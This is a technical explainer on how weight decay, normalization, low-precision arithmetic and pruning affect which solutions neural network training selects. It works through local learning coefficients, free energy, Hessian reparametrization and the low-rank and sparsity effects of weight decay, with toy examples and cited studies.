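# How weight decay, normalization, low precision and pruning affect which solutions neural network training finds

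## Loss landscapes, degeneracy and what it means for training to prefer a solution

A neural network is a function whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them step by step to reduce the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones on a set of examples. Modern networks usually have more weights than the examples can determine, so many different settings of the weights reach almost the same low loss. Some of these settings behave differently on new inputs.

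Which solution a training run finds depends on the data and on engineering decisions that people mostly make for other reasons, such as speed, stability or memory. Four of these decisions are very common. Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step. Normalization layers rescale the signals inside the network to a standard size. Low-precision arithmetic uses few bits to store weights or compute with them. Pruning permanently sets some weights to zero.

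Three claims about a choice such as weight decay or pruning need separate evidence: that it changes the loss around a solution, that it changes which solution training finds, and that the new solution is better. In *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, Levine (2026) treats the second claim as a research question in its own right: which of the many algorithms that fit the data does training select?

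### A model with three weights

Suppose a model computes f(x) = w₁w₂x + w₃x² and has one training example, with input x = 1 and target output 1. The squared-error loss is L = (w₁w₂ + w₃ − 1)², which is zero everywhere on the surface w₁w₂ + w₃ = 1.

The weights (1, 1, 0) and (10, 0.1, 0) both lie on that surface and are redundant, because both give the function f(x) = x. The weights (0, 0, 1) also lie on it, but they give f(x) = x². The two functions fit the training data equally well, even though at x = 3 the first returns 3 and the second returns 9.

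The loss landscape is the training loss as a function of all the weights. A basin is a connected region of low loss around a solution. Sharpness is the curvature of the loss at a solution, usually measured by the largest eigenvalue or the trace of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. A solution is degenerate if there are directions or regions around it in which the weights can change while the loss barely changes. Every solution of the three-weight model is degenerate, because two of the three directions run along the zero-loss surface. Real networks have the same kind of degeneracy. For example, if the weights leading out of a hidden unit are zero, the weights leading into it can take any value without changing the loss.

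### Counting low-loss weights

One way to measure degeneracy is to count. Draw a small ball around a solution, pick a tolerance ε, and let V(ε) be the volume of weight settings in the ball whose loss exceeds the solution's by less than ε. As ε shrinks towards zero,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC), and the whole number m is its multiplicity. A lower λ means that the volume shrinks more slowly, so the solution is more degenerate. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) adapted the law from Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory, a Bayesian theory of models in which different weights can give the same function, as they can in neural networks.

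Three losses with two weights show the range. Each reaches its minimum at the origin. The areas below are measured within the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, which has area 4.

| Loss | λ | Area where the loss is below ε | Area at ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | πε | 0.0003 |
| w₁² | 1/2 | 4ε^(1/2) | 0.04 |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | 1/4 | 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2) | 0.76 |

For w₁² + w₂², the low-loss region is a disc of radius √ε. For w₁², it is a strip of width 2√ε that runs the full height of the square. For w₁²w₂⁴, it is the set of points where |w₁|w₂² < √ε. Every w₁ in the square satisfies this when |w₂| is below ε^(1/4), but for larger |w₂|, |w₁| must be less than √ε/w₂². The region is therefore a thick cross, which covers almost a fifth of the square. Dividing ε by 16 divides the area of the disc by 16, the strip by 4 and the cross by roughly 2.

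Sharpness doesn't capture most of this. The losses w₁² + w₂² and w₁² have the same largest Hessian eigenvalue, 2, but the areas where they are below ε = 0.0001 differ by a factor of about 127. The Hessians of w₁²w₂⁴ and w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ are both zero at the origin, but their LLCs are 1/4 and 1/2, respectively.

For a product of even powers, such as w₁²w₂⁴, λ is the smallest reciprocal of a weight's power, and m is the number of weights that share that value. In w₁²w₂², both weights have the same power, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. The logarithmic factor raises its low-loss area at ε = 0.0001 to about 0.22, more than five times that of the plain strip. Hironaka's resolution of singularities, a theorem of algebraic geometry, shows that suitable changes of variable bring any analytic loss into this product form near a minimum. The general definition of λ relies on this result.

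If the loss curves upward in all d directions, λ = d/2. In simple degenerate cases, λ is half the number of directions that the data constrain, so it is 1/2 at every solution of the three-weight model. Lau and colleagues also describe λ as the number of extra bits of precision needed to halve an already small error.

*Almost Bayesian* (2025) notes that enlarging the ball can never raise λ, because the most degenerate point inside it determines the value. For the loss w₁²w₂⁴, a small ball around (0, 0.5) has λ = 1/2, and enlarging it to include the origin lowers λ to 1/4.

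### Sharpness depends on how one writes the weights

At any solution of the three-weight model, the Hessian has only one nonzero eigenvalue, 2(w₁² + w₂² + 1). This eigenvalue is 6 at (1, 1, 0) and about 202 at (10, 0.1, 0), although the model computes the same function at both points.

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) turned this observation into a general objection in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. In a network of rectified linear units, which pass positive signals through and block negative ones, multiplying the weights into a layer by a positive number α and dividing the weights out of it by α changes the Hessian but not the outputs. Dinh and colleagues proved that for every minimum with a nonzero Hessian, there are others that compute the same function and have a Hessian whose largest eigenvalue and trace are as large as one likes. More generally, if a change of variables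 has derivative matrix J, the Hessian H at a minimum becomes JᵀHJ, so a suitable choice of coordinates can make a sharp minimum flat or a flat one sharp.

Raw basin volume is no better as a measure of flatness. They showed that, with no limit on distance, the region of nearly constant loss around such a minimum has infinite volume, so all minima come out equally flat. They did not dispute the observation that the flatter minima found in practice had tended to generalize better, though *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) has since challenged that pattern with sharp minima found by training on larger datasets. They argued that flatness is meaningful only once someone has fixed the parametrization and justified that choice.

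The LLC avoids both problems. The ball keeps the volume finite. A change of variables that is smooth in both directions multiplies small volumes by a factor that stays between two positive constants, which changes c in the volume law but not λ. Lau and colleagues prove this and stress that it holds only because λ describes a limit, since the volume at any fixed ε does change. The change of variables must be smooth in both directions because one that flattens out at some point can alter the LLC there.

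### Free energy: loss against volume

Volume matters to a Bayesian learner because such a learner never settles on one setting of the weights. It gives every setting a probability proportional to a prior times exp(−nL), where n is the number of training examples and L the average loss on them. The probability of a whole region is the sum over its points, and the free energy F is minus the logarithm of that sum. For large n,

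F ≈ nL + λ log n,

where L is now the loss at the region's best point. The reason for the second term is short. With n examples, settings within about 1/n of the best loss still carry substantial probability. Their volume is about (1/n)^λ, and minus the logarithm of that is λ log n. A region with lower free energy holds more probability, by a factor equal to the exponential of the difference. If two solutions have equal loss, the one with the lower LLC wins. *Patterning* (2026), following Watanabe, uses the name internal model selection for this.

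When solutions have different losses, which one is preferred depends on n. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) works out a case with exact numbers. Superposition means using overlapping directions to represent more features than a layer has dimensions. The network in the paper compresses six input features, only one of which is active at a time, into two hidden dimensions and then outputs a reconstruction of all six. Each feature corresponds to an arrow in the plane, and at the important settings of the weights the tips of the arrows form a regular polygon. A pentagon represents five features and ignores the sixth, while a hexagon represents all six.

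The network has 12 weights and 6 biases. Rotating all the arrows together changes nothing, which leaves 17 directions that matter at the hexagon, so λ = 17/2 = 8.5. At the pentagon the ignored feature's arrow and bias can also vary, three more free directions, so λ = 14/2 = 7. The losses are 0.06874 for the pentagon and 0.04819 for the hexagon. The two-term formula, with natural logarithms, then gives these free energies:

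| Training examples | Pentagon | Hexagon |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50.8 | 54.7 |
| 445 | 73.3 | 73.3 |
| 1,000 | 117.1 | 106.9 |

At 200 examples the pentagon is about 46 times as probable as the hexagon, despite its higher loss. At 1,000 examples the hexagon is more than 20,000 times as probable as the pentagon. The loss term grows in proportion to the number of examples, n, and the complexity term grows only in proportion to log n, so the hexagon's better fit must eventually make it more probable. Chen and colleagues also included a constant from the prior, which gives less probability to the hexagon's larger weights. This moves the point where the two are equally probable from about 445 examples to 601. They then sampled the Bayesian posterior, the probability distribution over weights given the data, on ten datasets at each size. The samples switched from pentagons to hexagons between 600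 and 700 examples. This is good agreement for a formula that holds only as n goes to infinity, though their classification of the samples became unreliable below 400 examples.

### Estimating the LLC

Nobody can compute λ exactly for a large network. The usual estimator randomly samples weights near the trained solution and measures their excess loss, which is how much the loss rises above the solution's. It draws weights with probability proportional to exp(−t × excess loss). If the low-loss volume grows as ε^λ, the average excess loss is λ/t, so multiplying that average by t recovers λ. Lau and colleagues set t = n/log n. With 10,000 examples, t is about 1,086, and a solution with λ = 1 should have an average excess loss of 0.00092.

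They draw the weights with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. The run starts from the trained weights. Each step moves slightly downhill on a small batch of data, adds random noise, and pulls the weights back towards the starting point with strength γ. This pull replaces the ball. They then discard the early part of the run, average the loss over the rest, subtract the starting loss and multiply by t.

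Several sampler settings can make the estimate unreliable. If the steps are too small or too few, the sampler does not travel far enough and the estimate is too low. If the steps are too large, the computation becomes numerically unstable. If the sampler moves into a region of lower loss than its starting point, it returns a negative LLC, which is impossible for the true quantity. If the pull toward the starting point is too strong, the estimate no longer reflects the shape of the loss. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), which applies the LLC to grokking (the appearance of good held-out performance long after a network has fitted its training data), explains that the choice of t is also a compromise. A larger t keeps the samples local and reduces bias but makes the average noisier, while too small a t lets the sampler cross into another basin.

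Lau and colleagues tested their LLC estimates on deep linear networks, which are stacks of matrices with nothing nonlinear between them, because exact learning coefficients are known for these networks. The estimates closely followed the theoretical values in networks of up to 100 million weights. However, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) point out in *From Global to Local* that the test compared estimates at randomly generated solutions with the smallest LLC of any solution of the network, which is only a lower bound on the correct value at those solutions.

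Hitchcock and Hoogland tested five samplers on solutions whose local learning coefficient (LLC) they could calculate exactly. Plain Langevin sampling was accurate at ordinary solutions but consistently underestimated the LLC at the most degenerate ones. In a small transformer, it could return plausible but wrong values with no warning sign. Samplers that adapt the step size to each weight worked across a wider range of settings and ranked solutions more accurately, although they overestimated the LLC at ordinary solutions. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), which connects the LLC to how far a model can be compressed, uses an adaptive sampler of this type on transformers.

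Theory offers little reassurance about these samplers, because the standard convergence proofs assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows. The loss of a deep linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, which breaks that limit when N exceeds 1. The samplers' performance is an empirical finding that has not been explained.

The estimates did worst in the most recent test. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) presents an algorithm that computes λ exactly for a class of models with two parameters, and compares it with plain Langevin sampling on small networks that reuse the same weights in every layer. With squaring as the activation, the true LLC falls from 0.75 at depth one to 3/124, about 0.024, at depth five. The estimates fell from 0.677 to 0.006, so they were always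 too low, and the error grew from 9.7% to 75.2%. All the estimates used the same sampler settings, and careful tuning might have improved them. They preserved the order of the depths but not always the order of the activations. At depth two, the network with cubes has a higher true LLC than the one with fourth powers (0.188 against 0.15) but received a lower estimate (0.081 against 0.093).

So we can learn little from a single LLC estimate for a real network, but more from a clear difference between two models measured with the same sampler settings. Lau and colleagues use their estimates this way for image classifiers, where there are no true values to calibrate against. Even then, comparisons between engineering choices can be unreliable, because the step size and the pull work on ordinary distances between weights. If one training method leaves the weights ten times smaller than another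 does, the same settings probe a neighbourhood that is larger relative to the weights. Rescaling doesn't change the exact LLC, but it may change the estimate.

### Bayesian preference and gradient descent

Bayesian learning trades loss against volume. Networks, however, learn by stochastic gradient descent or a variant, which moves a single setting of the weights downhill on noisy gradient estimates for a finite number of steps and never adds up volumes. Intuitively, a large low-loss region should be easier to hit by accident and harder to leave, but Lau and colleagues say that the LLC's role in steering learning is rigorous only in the Bayesian case. They suspect it extends to gradient descent.

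Chen and colleagues compared the two in their toy model. They trained it by gradient descent on 1,000 examples, starting near a high-loss, four-sided arrangement of the arrows to make any transitions easier to see. In a second experiment, they started 400 runs from samples of the posterior at 100 examples. The loss stayed level for long stretches and then dropped suddenly, and the level stretches matched the same polygons that dominate the Bayesian posterior. The estimated LLC jumped with each drop in loss. Gradient descent in this model thus moves from simple solutions that fit poorly to complex ones that fit better, much as the posterior does when the number of examples grows.

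The match is incomplete because no gradient descent run went from the pentagon to the hexagon, the transition that the free energy formula handles best. The recorded transitions end at a four-sided arrangement, at the pentagon, or at a close variant of the pentagon. Yet at 1,000 examples the formula, with the prior's constant included, makes the hexagon more than a thousand times as probable as the pentagon. Chen and colleagues note that the switch may be possible but rare at each step, and that in general two regions may lie far apart or have a high barrier between them. Gradient descent has to get over such a barrier to reach the other region, while a Bayesian learner can shift its probability there without doing so.

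They therefore propose the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which is weaker than equivalence and says that every transition in training has a corresponding transition in the posterior. The converse is false if the pentagon result holds up. Most of the transitions they saw passed the test. Two were inconclusive because they would happen at so few examples that small errors in λ or the constants determine the result. These findings are for a network with 18 parameters. Nobody has proved that gradient descent in a network of practical size favours low free energy, or that the number of training steps can stand in for the number of examples.

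Experiments on larger networks give similar evidence. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all gave lower estimated LLCs and higher test accuracy, even though the training loss reached zero in most runs. None of these three settings appears in the Bayesian theory's free energy formula, so the optimizer evidently affects how degenerate the final solution is in a way the theory doesn't account for.

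### Four ways an engineering choice can act

A training choice can change the objective. Weight decay, in its simplest form, does this by adding a penalty on the sum of squared weights. With a tiny penalty of this kind, the zero-loss solutions of the three-weight model no longer all have the same objective value. The minimum is now close to (0, 0, 1), where the sum of squares is 1, compared with 2 at (1, 1, 0). Training that reaches this minimum returns x², which is the wrong function if the intended one was x.

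It can also change the map from weights to function, as normalization layers do. Lau and colleagues give a one-weight example, f = w⁸f₁ + (1 − w⁸)f₂, where f₁ is a simple function and f₂ is a random lookup table. The solution w = 1 gives f₁ and has λ = 1/2. The solution w = 0 gives the lookup table and has λ = 1/16, because w⁸ is very flat near zero. If both solutions fit the data equally well, a Bayesian learner would favor the lookup table. If w⁸ is replaced by w, both solutions have λ = 1/2 and this preference disappears, although the model can still express the same functions. A low LLC means that a solution is easy for this particular model to specify, so changing the map can change which solutions have a low LLC.

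The optimizer's path can change even when the loss and the map stay the same. In the three-weight model, the gradient for w₁ is proportional to w₂, and the gradient for w₂ is proportional to w₁. If both start at zero, neither ever moves, so only w₃ changes and training ends at x². If the weights start at (0.9, 0.9, 0), training with small steps ends at roughly 0.93x + 0.07x². Learning rate, batch size and the rounding errors of low-precision arithmetic also affect the path.

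Finally, a choice can restrict the set of allowed weights. Pruning w₃ leaves x as the only function that fits the example, and pruning w₁ leaves only x². Low precision restricts the weights to a grid, so training with rounded weights can affect both the path training takes and the allowed set. The settings (1, 1, 0) and (10, 0.1, 0) compute the same function before rounding. Rounding every weight to the nearest multiple of 0.5 leaves the first unchanged but turns the second into (10, 0, 0), which outputs zero for every input.

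## How weight decay reshapes the loss: broken symmetries, sparsity and low rank

Weight decay comes in two forms. The L2 penalty adds γ times the sum of squared weights to the loss, where γ sets the penalty's strength. Decoupled decay leaves the loss unchanged and shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, separately from the gradient update. The two are equivalent under plain stochastic gradient descent, because the penalty's gradient for a weight w is 2γw. A step with learning rate η therefore multiplies w by 1 − 2ηγ and subtracts η times the gradient of the original loss.

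### Where the two forms differ

Many networks are trained with Adam, an optimizer that divides each weight's gradient by a running average of that gradient's recent size. If the loss includes an L2 penalty, Adam divides the penalty's gradient too. If two weights both equal 1 but have typical gradients of 10 and 0.1, a small L2 penalty shrinks the second about 100 times as fast as the first.

In *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) introduced AdamW, which moves the shrinkage outside Adam's division so that all weights shrink at the same rate. They proved that no L2 coefficient reproduces decoupled decay when the optimizer rescales some directions more than others. If Adam's divisors stayed fixed, decoupled decay would be equivalent to an L2 penalty that counts each squared weight in proportion to its divisor, but in practice the divisors change at every step.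 On image recognition, AdamW's test error was about 15% lower, in relative terms, than that of Adam with an L2 penalty.

It is less clear what AdamW minimizes. Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, proved that if full-batch AdamW converges, it reaches a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for minimizing the original loss with no weight larger than 1/δ in magnitude, where δ is the decay coefficient. This is roughly because Adam moves a weight by at most about the learning rate η per step while decay pulls it back by ηδ|w|, and these balance at |w| = 1/δ. With the common setting δ = 0.1, the limit is 10, and a weight that settles inside it ends up with no penalty.

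Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, keep the tiny constant ε that Adam adds to its divisors and get a slightly different answer. For small weights, training then ends at the same point as it would with an L2 penalty with γ = εδ/2, which is 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ for ε = 10⁻⁸ and δ = 0.1. Both results assume that training converges completely. In real runs, noise from small batches keeps the divisors well above ε, which should make the decay matter more. Most theory covers the L2 penalty, so we need experiments to check whether its predictions hold for AdamW.

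### A product of two weights

Suppose the product of two weights should match a positive target c, and training minimizes

F(a, b) = (ab − c)² + γ(a² + b²).

Without the penalty, the minima form the curve ab = c. The data constrain only the direction across the curve, so λ = 1/2. The curvature in that direction is 2(a² + b²). It is lowest at a = b, where it equals 4c, and grows without limit as either a or b moves far from zero.

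With the penalty, setting both derivatives to zero gives

b(ab − c) + γa = 0 and a(ab − c) + γb = 0.

Multiplying the left equation by a and the right one by b, then subtracting, gives γ(a² − b²) = 0, so a = b or a = −b. The case a = −b works only at the origin. Substituting a = b gives a = 0 or a² = c − γ.

For γ between 0 and c, the curve has therefore shrunk to two isolated minima, a = b = √(c − γ) and its mirror image with both signs flipped, where ab = c − γ. At each minimum, the curvature is 4(c − γ) in the direction where the two weights grow together and 4γ in the direction where one grows as the other shrinks. Both curvatures are positive, so λ = 1.

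At γ = c, the two minima merge at the origin and F becomes c² + c(a − b)² + a²b². Near the origin, F increases with the fourth power of distance along the line a = b and with the square of distance across it. These two directions contribute 1/4 and 1/2 to λ, so λ = 3/4. When γ > c, the origin is the only minimum, with curvatures 2(γ − c) and 2(γ + c), and λ is 1 again.

For c = 1 the numbers are:

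| γ | Best ab | Error (ab − c)² | Curvatures of F | λ of F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 and 4 (at a = b) | 1/2 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.4 and 3.6 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 and 2 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.4 and 3.6 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 and 4 | 3/4 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 and 5 | 1 |

*On the Loss Landscape Geometry of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization* (Kamber and Parhi, 2026) extends this analysis to products of any number of weights. Except at two values of the target, all the global minima give the same product and have the same Hessian eigenvalues. With weight decay, the rescaling that Dinh and colleagues used to make a minimum arbitrarily sharp raises the loss, because unbalanced factors have a larger sum of squares.

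### Why a squared penalty produces zeros

For a given product p = ab, the smallest possible value of a² + b² is 2|p|, which it takes when |a| = |b|. Choosing the best factors for each product therefore turns the problem into minimizing

(p − c)² + 2γ|p|.

This is an L1 penalty, meaning a penalty on the absolute value. The slope of p² shrinks to zero as p approaches zero, but the slope of |p| does not, so an L1 penalty can push a small value all the way to zero. The best product is c − γ if c exceeds γ and zero otherwise. In contrast, a single weight w with the loss (w − c)² + γw² would end at c/(1 + γ), which is nonzero whenever c is nonzero.

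With γ = 0.5 and three separate targets of 2, 1 and 0.3, single weights end at 1.33, 0.67 and 0.2, while products of two weights end at 1.5, 0.5 and 0. The penalty is the same function of the weights in both cases, and only the map from weights to outputs differs.

The L1 form holds exactly only when the factors are balanced, and training brings this about. In the limit of small steps, the contributions of the data to the change in a² − b² cancel, which leaves

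d(a² − b²)/dt = −4γ(a² − b²).

The imbalance thus decays exponentially, whatever the data are. Without a penalty it never changes.

Matrices behave the same way. If a network uses two weight matrices A and B only through the product ABᵀ, then half the sum of their squared entries is at least the nuclear norm of the product, the sum of its singular values. A matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches space along a set of perpendicular directions, and its rank is the number of singular values that are not zero. Kobayashi and colleagues show that the local minima of the L2-penalized loss correspond to local minima of the loss with a nuclear-norm penalty, restricted to the ranks that the factors can produce. The nuclear norm acts as an L1 penalty on the singular values, so it sets the small ones to zero and lowers the rank.

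They tested this by fitting a product of two 5-by-5 matrices to a target with singular values 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. With a penalty equivalent to γ = 0.4, the theory predicts singular values of 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, so the rank drops from five to three. As predicted, the measured singular values fell linearly as the penalty increased, until they reached zero. Applying the same penalty to a single matrix would have divided all five values by 1.4 and left the rank at five.

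### Low rank in attention layers and other networks

Attention layers, in which a transformer combines information from different tokens, contain two such products. The query and key matrices, which determine how strongly one token influences another, act only through their product. The value matrix and the output projection also multiply each other directly.

Kobayashi and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with AdamW to recall which token had followed another earlier in a sequence. More decay on the attention weights gave products of lower rank. It also made the factors balance faster, although the proof of exponential balancing does not cover AdamW. The rank also fell in a vision transformer trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs and in small language models, though *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) finds nearly full rank at the default decay of 0.1.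 In the published weights of the 7-billion-parameter language model Llama 2, the query and key matrices are mostly balanced, as the theory predicts, but there is no copy of the model trained without decay to compare it with.

Lower rank was not always better. Kobayashi and colleagues trained language models with 125 million parameters on 10 billion tokens and varied the decay of the attention layers and the feed-forward layers separately. The table shows test perplexity, a measure of prediction error, with feed-forward decay fixed at 0.25:

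| Attention decay | Test perplexity |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11.63 |
| 0.1 | 11.52 |
| 0.25 | 11.58 |

The differences are small but larger than the standard errors, which are about 0.03 for most of these runs. Feed-forward decay had a larger effect. Raising it from 0 to 0.25, with attention decay at 0.1, lowered perplexity from 11.92 to 11.52. The exact argument about products does not apply to the feed-forward matrices because there is a nonlinearity between them. Lower rank in attention therefore cannot account for most of the benefit of decay here.

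Weight decay can also lower rank in networks that don't multiply their weight matrices together directly. In *Approaching Deep Learning through the Spectral Dynamics of Weights*, Yunis, Patel and colleagues (2024) found that decay lowered the effective rank of weight matrices, a measure of how evenly the singular values are spread, in networks for image classification, image generation, speech recognition and language. Theories of deep linear networks usually assume that the main directions of consecutive layers line up, but in these networks they generally did not, although decay sometimes increased the alignment. The mechanism may therefore differ from the one in the two-factor example.

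### Mirror symmetries

As Ziyin shows in *Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning* (2024), sparsity and low rank are two cases of a more general result. A loss has a mirror symmetry if reflecting the weights across some line, plane or other subspace leaves it unchanged. The loss (ab − c)² has one across the line a = b, because swapping the weights doesn't change their product. It also has one through the origin, because flipping both signs doesn't change the product either. Ziyin's theorem has four parts:

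- At any point on the mirror, the gradient points along the mirror. This is true for every batch of data, so gradient descent that lands exactly on the mirror stays there.
- The Hessian at such a point splits into a block for directions along the mirror and a block for directions across it.
- For any point off the mirror, a large enough penalty makes the nearest point on the mirror better.
- If the curvature of the loss has a lower bound, there is a finite penalty above which every minimum lies on the mirror.

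The last two parts follow from geometry. Projecting a point onto the mirror shortens the weight vector, so a strong enough penalty outweighs any increase in the loss. The penalty also acts as an L1 penalty on the squared distance from the mirror. If s is the signed distance, the loss is the same at s and −s, so it depends on s only through z = s², and the penalty γs² is linear in z.

The structure that weight decay favors depends on the symmetry. If multiplying one group of weights and dividing another by the same number changes nothing, both groups go to zero, which gives sparsity. If rotating the hidden directions changes nothing, decay favors low rank. If swapping two neurons changes nothing, decay favors making them identical. Ziyin trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and found that neurons in the next-to-last layer formed blocks with nearly identical activity when training used weight decay,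 but rarely did so without it.

The theorem guarantees a finite threshold, but that threshold may lie outside the range people use. In the two-factor problem, the weights converge to the line a = b for any positive γ, but they converge to the origin only if γ ≥ c. In general, gradient descent is attracted to a mirror when the penalty's curvature exceeds the loss's steepest downward curvature across that mirror.

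Gradient noise can have the same effect without any decay. Suppose the curvature across a mirror is 4 on half the batches and −5 on the other half, and the learning rate is 0.3. A step then multiplies the distance from the mirror by 0.2 or 2.5, so a typical pair of steps, one of each kind, halves it. The weights collapse onto the mirror even though the average curvature, −0.5, would push them away from it. In Ziyin's matrix factorization experiment, noisier gradients gave solutions of lower rank, and this tendency disappeared when residual connections removed the rotation symmetry. A network's low rank therefore doesn't prove that weight decay caused it.

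### More degenerate in one function, less in another

The two-factor example seems to undermine the idea that training favors degenerate solutions. Nearly every penalty in the table raises λ from 1/2 to 1, and people train many networks with weight decay.

The apparent contradiction comes from treating the penalized objective and the original loss as one function. A point can be highly degenerate in the original loss and not degenerate at all in the penalized objective. For example, suppose a hidden unit that is not needed to fit the data has incoming weights a₁ and a₂ and outgoing weight b, and adds b²(a₁² + a₂²) to the loss. If training reaches a₁ = a₂ = 0 and b = 1, the loss is at its minimum and the data constrain two directions, so λ = 1. Weight decay then shrinks b to zero without raising the original loss. At the origin, λ for the original loss is only 1/2, because a small b alone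 is enough to keep the loss low. The penalized objective curves upward in all three directions there, so its λ is 3/2.

This holds for any group of weights that can shrink to zero while the original loss stays at its minimum. Every small ball around the end point contains points the weights passed through on the way, and enlarging a ball cannot raise λ, so the end point is at least as degenerate as the points just before it.

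Decay also shrinks weights needed to fit the data. In the two-factor problem, it leaves the product γ short of its target. The resulting point is not a minimum of the original loss, so the LLC of that loss is not strictly defined there. A network trained with heavy decay can look simpler just because it fits the data less well, so it matters to compare networks at the same loss.

An L2 penalty breaks the symmetries that change the size of the weights but leaves rotations intact, so the penalized objective can still be degenerate. Suppose a and b are instead vectors with two entries each, and their product is the dot product. Rotating both vectors together changes neither the dot product nor the sum of squares, so for γ between 0 and c the minima form a circle. The penalized λ is then 3/2, compared with 2 for four nondegenerate directions.

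### A fixed prior or a penalty that grows with the data

The usual Bayesian justification for the L2 penalty is a Gaussian prior, which makes large weights improbable. Neither a fixed Gaussian prior nor a smooth change of variables changes λ, because each only rescales small volumes by a bounded factor.

Ordinary training instead adds a penalty γ‖w‖² to the average loss L, where γ is fixed and ‖w‖² is the sum of squared weights. The Bayesian counterpart gives each setting of the weights a probability proportional to exp(−n(L + γ‖w‖²)), where n is the number of examples. The penalty is then equivalent to a Gaussian prior with variance 1/(2nγ), which narrows as n grows. Because the penalty term and the loss term both scale with n, the relevant λ is that of the penalized objective.

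In the two-factor problem, the complexity term in the free energy is then log n, compared with ½ log n for a fixed prior (9.2 and 4.6 at 10,000 examples). The difference matters only if nγ is large. With γ = 10⁻⁶ and 10,000 examples, nγ is 0.01, and the penalty acts like a weak fixed prior. An LLC measured on a network trained with weight decay is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the sampler used the original or the penalized loss.

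### Effects that outlast the penalty

Weight decay also changes the path of training, and this effect can persist after the decay stops. Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz (2025), in *Mirror, Mirror of the Flow*, study how an explicit penalty alters implicit bias, the preference that an optimizer has among solutions even without a penalty. The two-factor model shows the mechanism. Without a penalty, the product p = ab moves at a speed proportional to a² + b², which can be rewritten as

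√((a² − b²)² + 4p²).

If the imbalance a² − b² is large, this speed hardly depends on p, and training changes p much as ordinary gradient descent directly on p would. Among solutions that fit equally well, it tends to reach one close to its starting point in Euclidean distance. If the imbalance is near zero, the speed is about 2|p|, so large products change much faster than small ones. That favors solutions with a few large products and many near zero.

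Decay reduces the imbalance between the factors. Without a penalty the imbalance stays constant, so the reduction remains when training continues with γ = 0. The product can then return from c − γ to c while the factors stay balanced. Jacobs and colleagues prove a version of this for a class of models in which the total amount of past decay determines the preference. For linear regression with more weights than data points, they identify the solution training reaches if it fits the data perfectly after decay stops.

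In a test where the correct answer was a known sparse matrix, switching decay off partway through training recovered the matrix, while constant decay kept training from reaching it. In another experiment, a vision transformer was fine-tuned on ImageNet for 300 epochs, with decay switched off at epoch 150. Accuracy on held-out images could be more than 1% higher than with constant decay at a similar ratio of nuclear norm to overall size. This is some evidence that the preference for low rank can help once the penalty no longer limits the fit, although the theory's assumptions do not strictly hold for transformers.

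### Bad minima and collapse

When a model is a product of two matrices trained with weight decay, every point with zero gradient is either a global minimum or a saddle with a direction that curves downward, which gradient descent almost always escapes. *A Complete Loss Landscape Analysis of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization* (Chen, Jiang and Wang, 2025) shows that this fails for three or more matrices, where weight decay can create local minima that are not global, even though it adds upward curvature everywhere. The paper also proves a weaker guarantee, that every point with zero gradient is a local minimum or an escapable saddle if and only if the product of the weight decay strengths avoids a finite set of values.

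Nonlinear networks need far more weights than linear ones to get a favorable landscape. *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Regularization Requires Both Large Overparametrization and Initialization* (Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues, 2025) studies networks with one hidden layer of rectified linear units, trained with weight decay. It divides weight space into regions by which units are active on which examples. With n examples and d inputs, nearly all regions contain a global minimum and no worse local minimum if the number of hidden units is at least of order nᵈ or 2ⁿ, whichever is smaller, up to a logarithmic factor. Some datasets require this many units. Without weight decay, about n/d units are enough to make bad minima rare.

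Ignoring constants, 100 examples with 10 inputs require about 10 units without the penalty and 10²⁰ with it, because many settings of the weights fit the data but few do so with the smallest sum of squares. These results count regions without weighting them by size, so they don't give the probability that training fails. Even in a favorable landscape, training from small weights can end at a solution with few active units and a larger sum of squares than necessary.

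Too much weight decay makes the best product zero. With two factors, each singular value of the product shrinks gradually as the decay strength γ rises, and reaches zero when γ equals the corresponding singular value of the target. The whole product is therefore zero once γ reaches the target's largest singular value. With three factors, the product can drop to zero abruptly. Kamber and Parhi's formula implies that for a target of 1, the best product falls to 0.5 as γ rises to about 0.40 and then jumps to zero.

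Training can also collapse well below that threshold. With three factors, the origin is a local minimum for every positive γ, because near zero the product is much smaller than the penalty. At γ = 0.1 and a target of 1, the best product is about 0.90, but three equal weights that start below about 0.1 shrink to zero. Once all the factors are exactly zero, their gradients are also zero, so switching off the decay does not bring them back. Ziyin attributes the loss of plasticity, in which networks trained on one task after another become worse at learning, to this kind of trap. He also finds that adding noise to the gradients lets training escape it.

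## Weight decay and the switch from memorizing to generalizing

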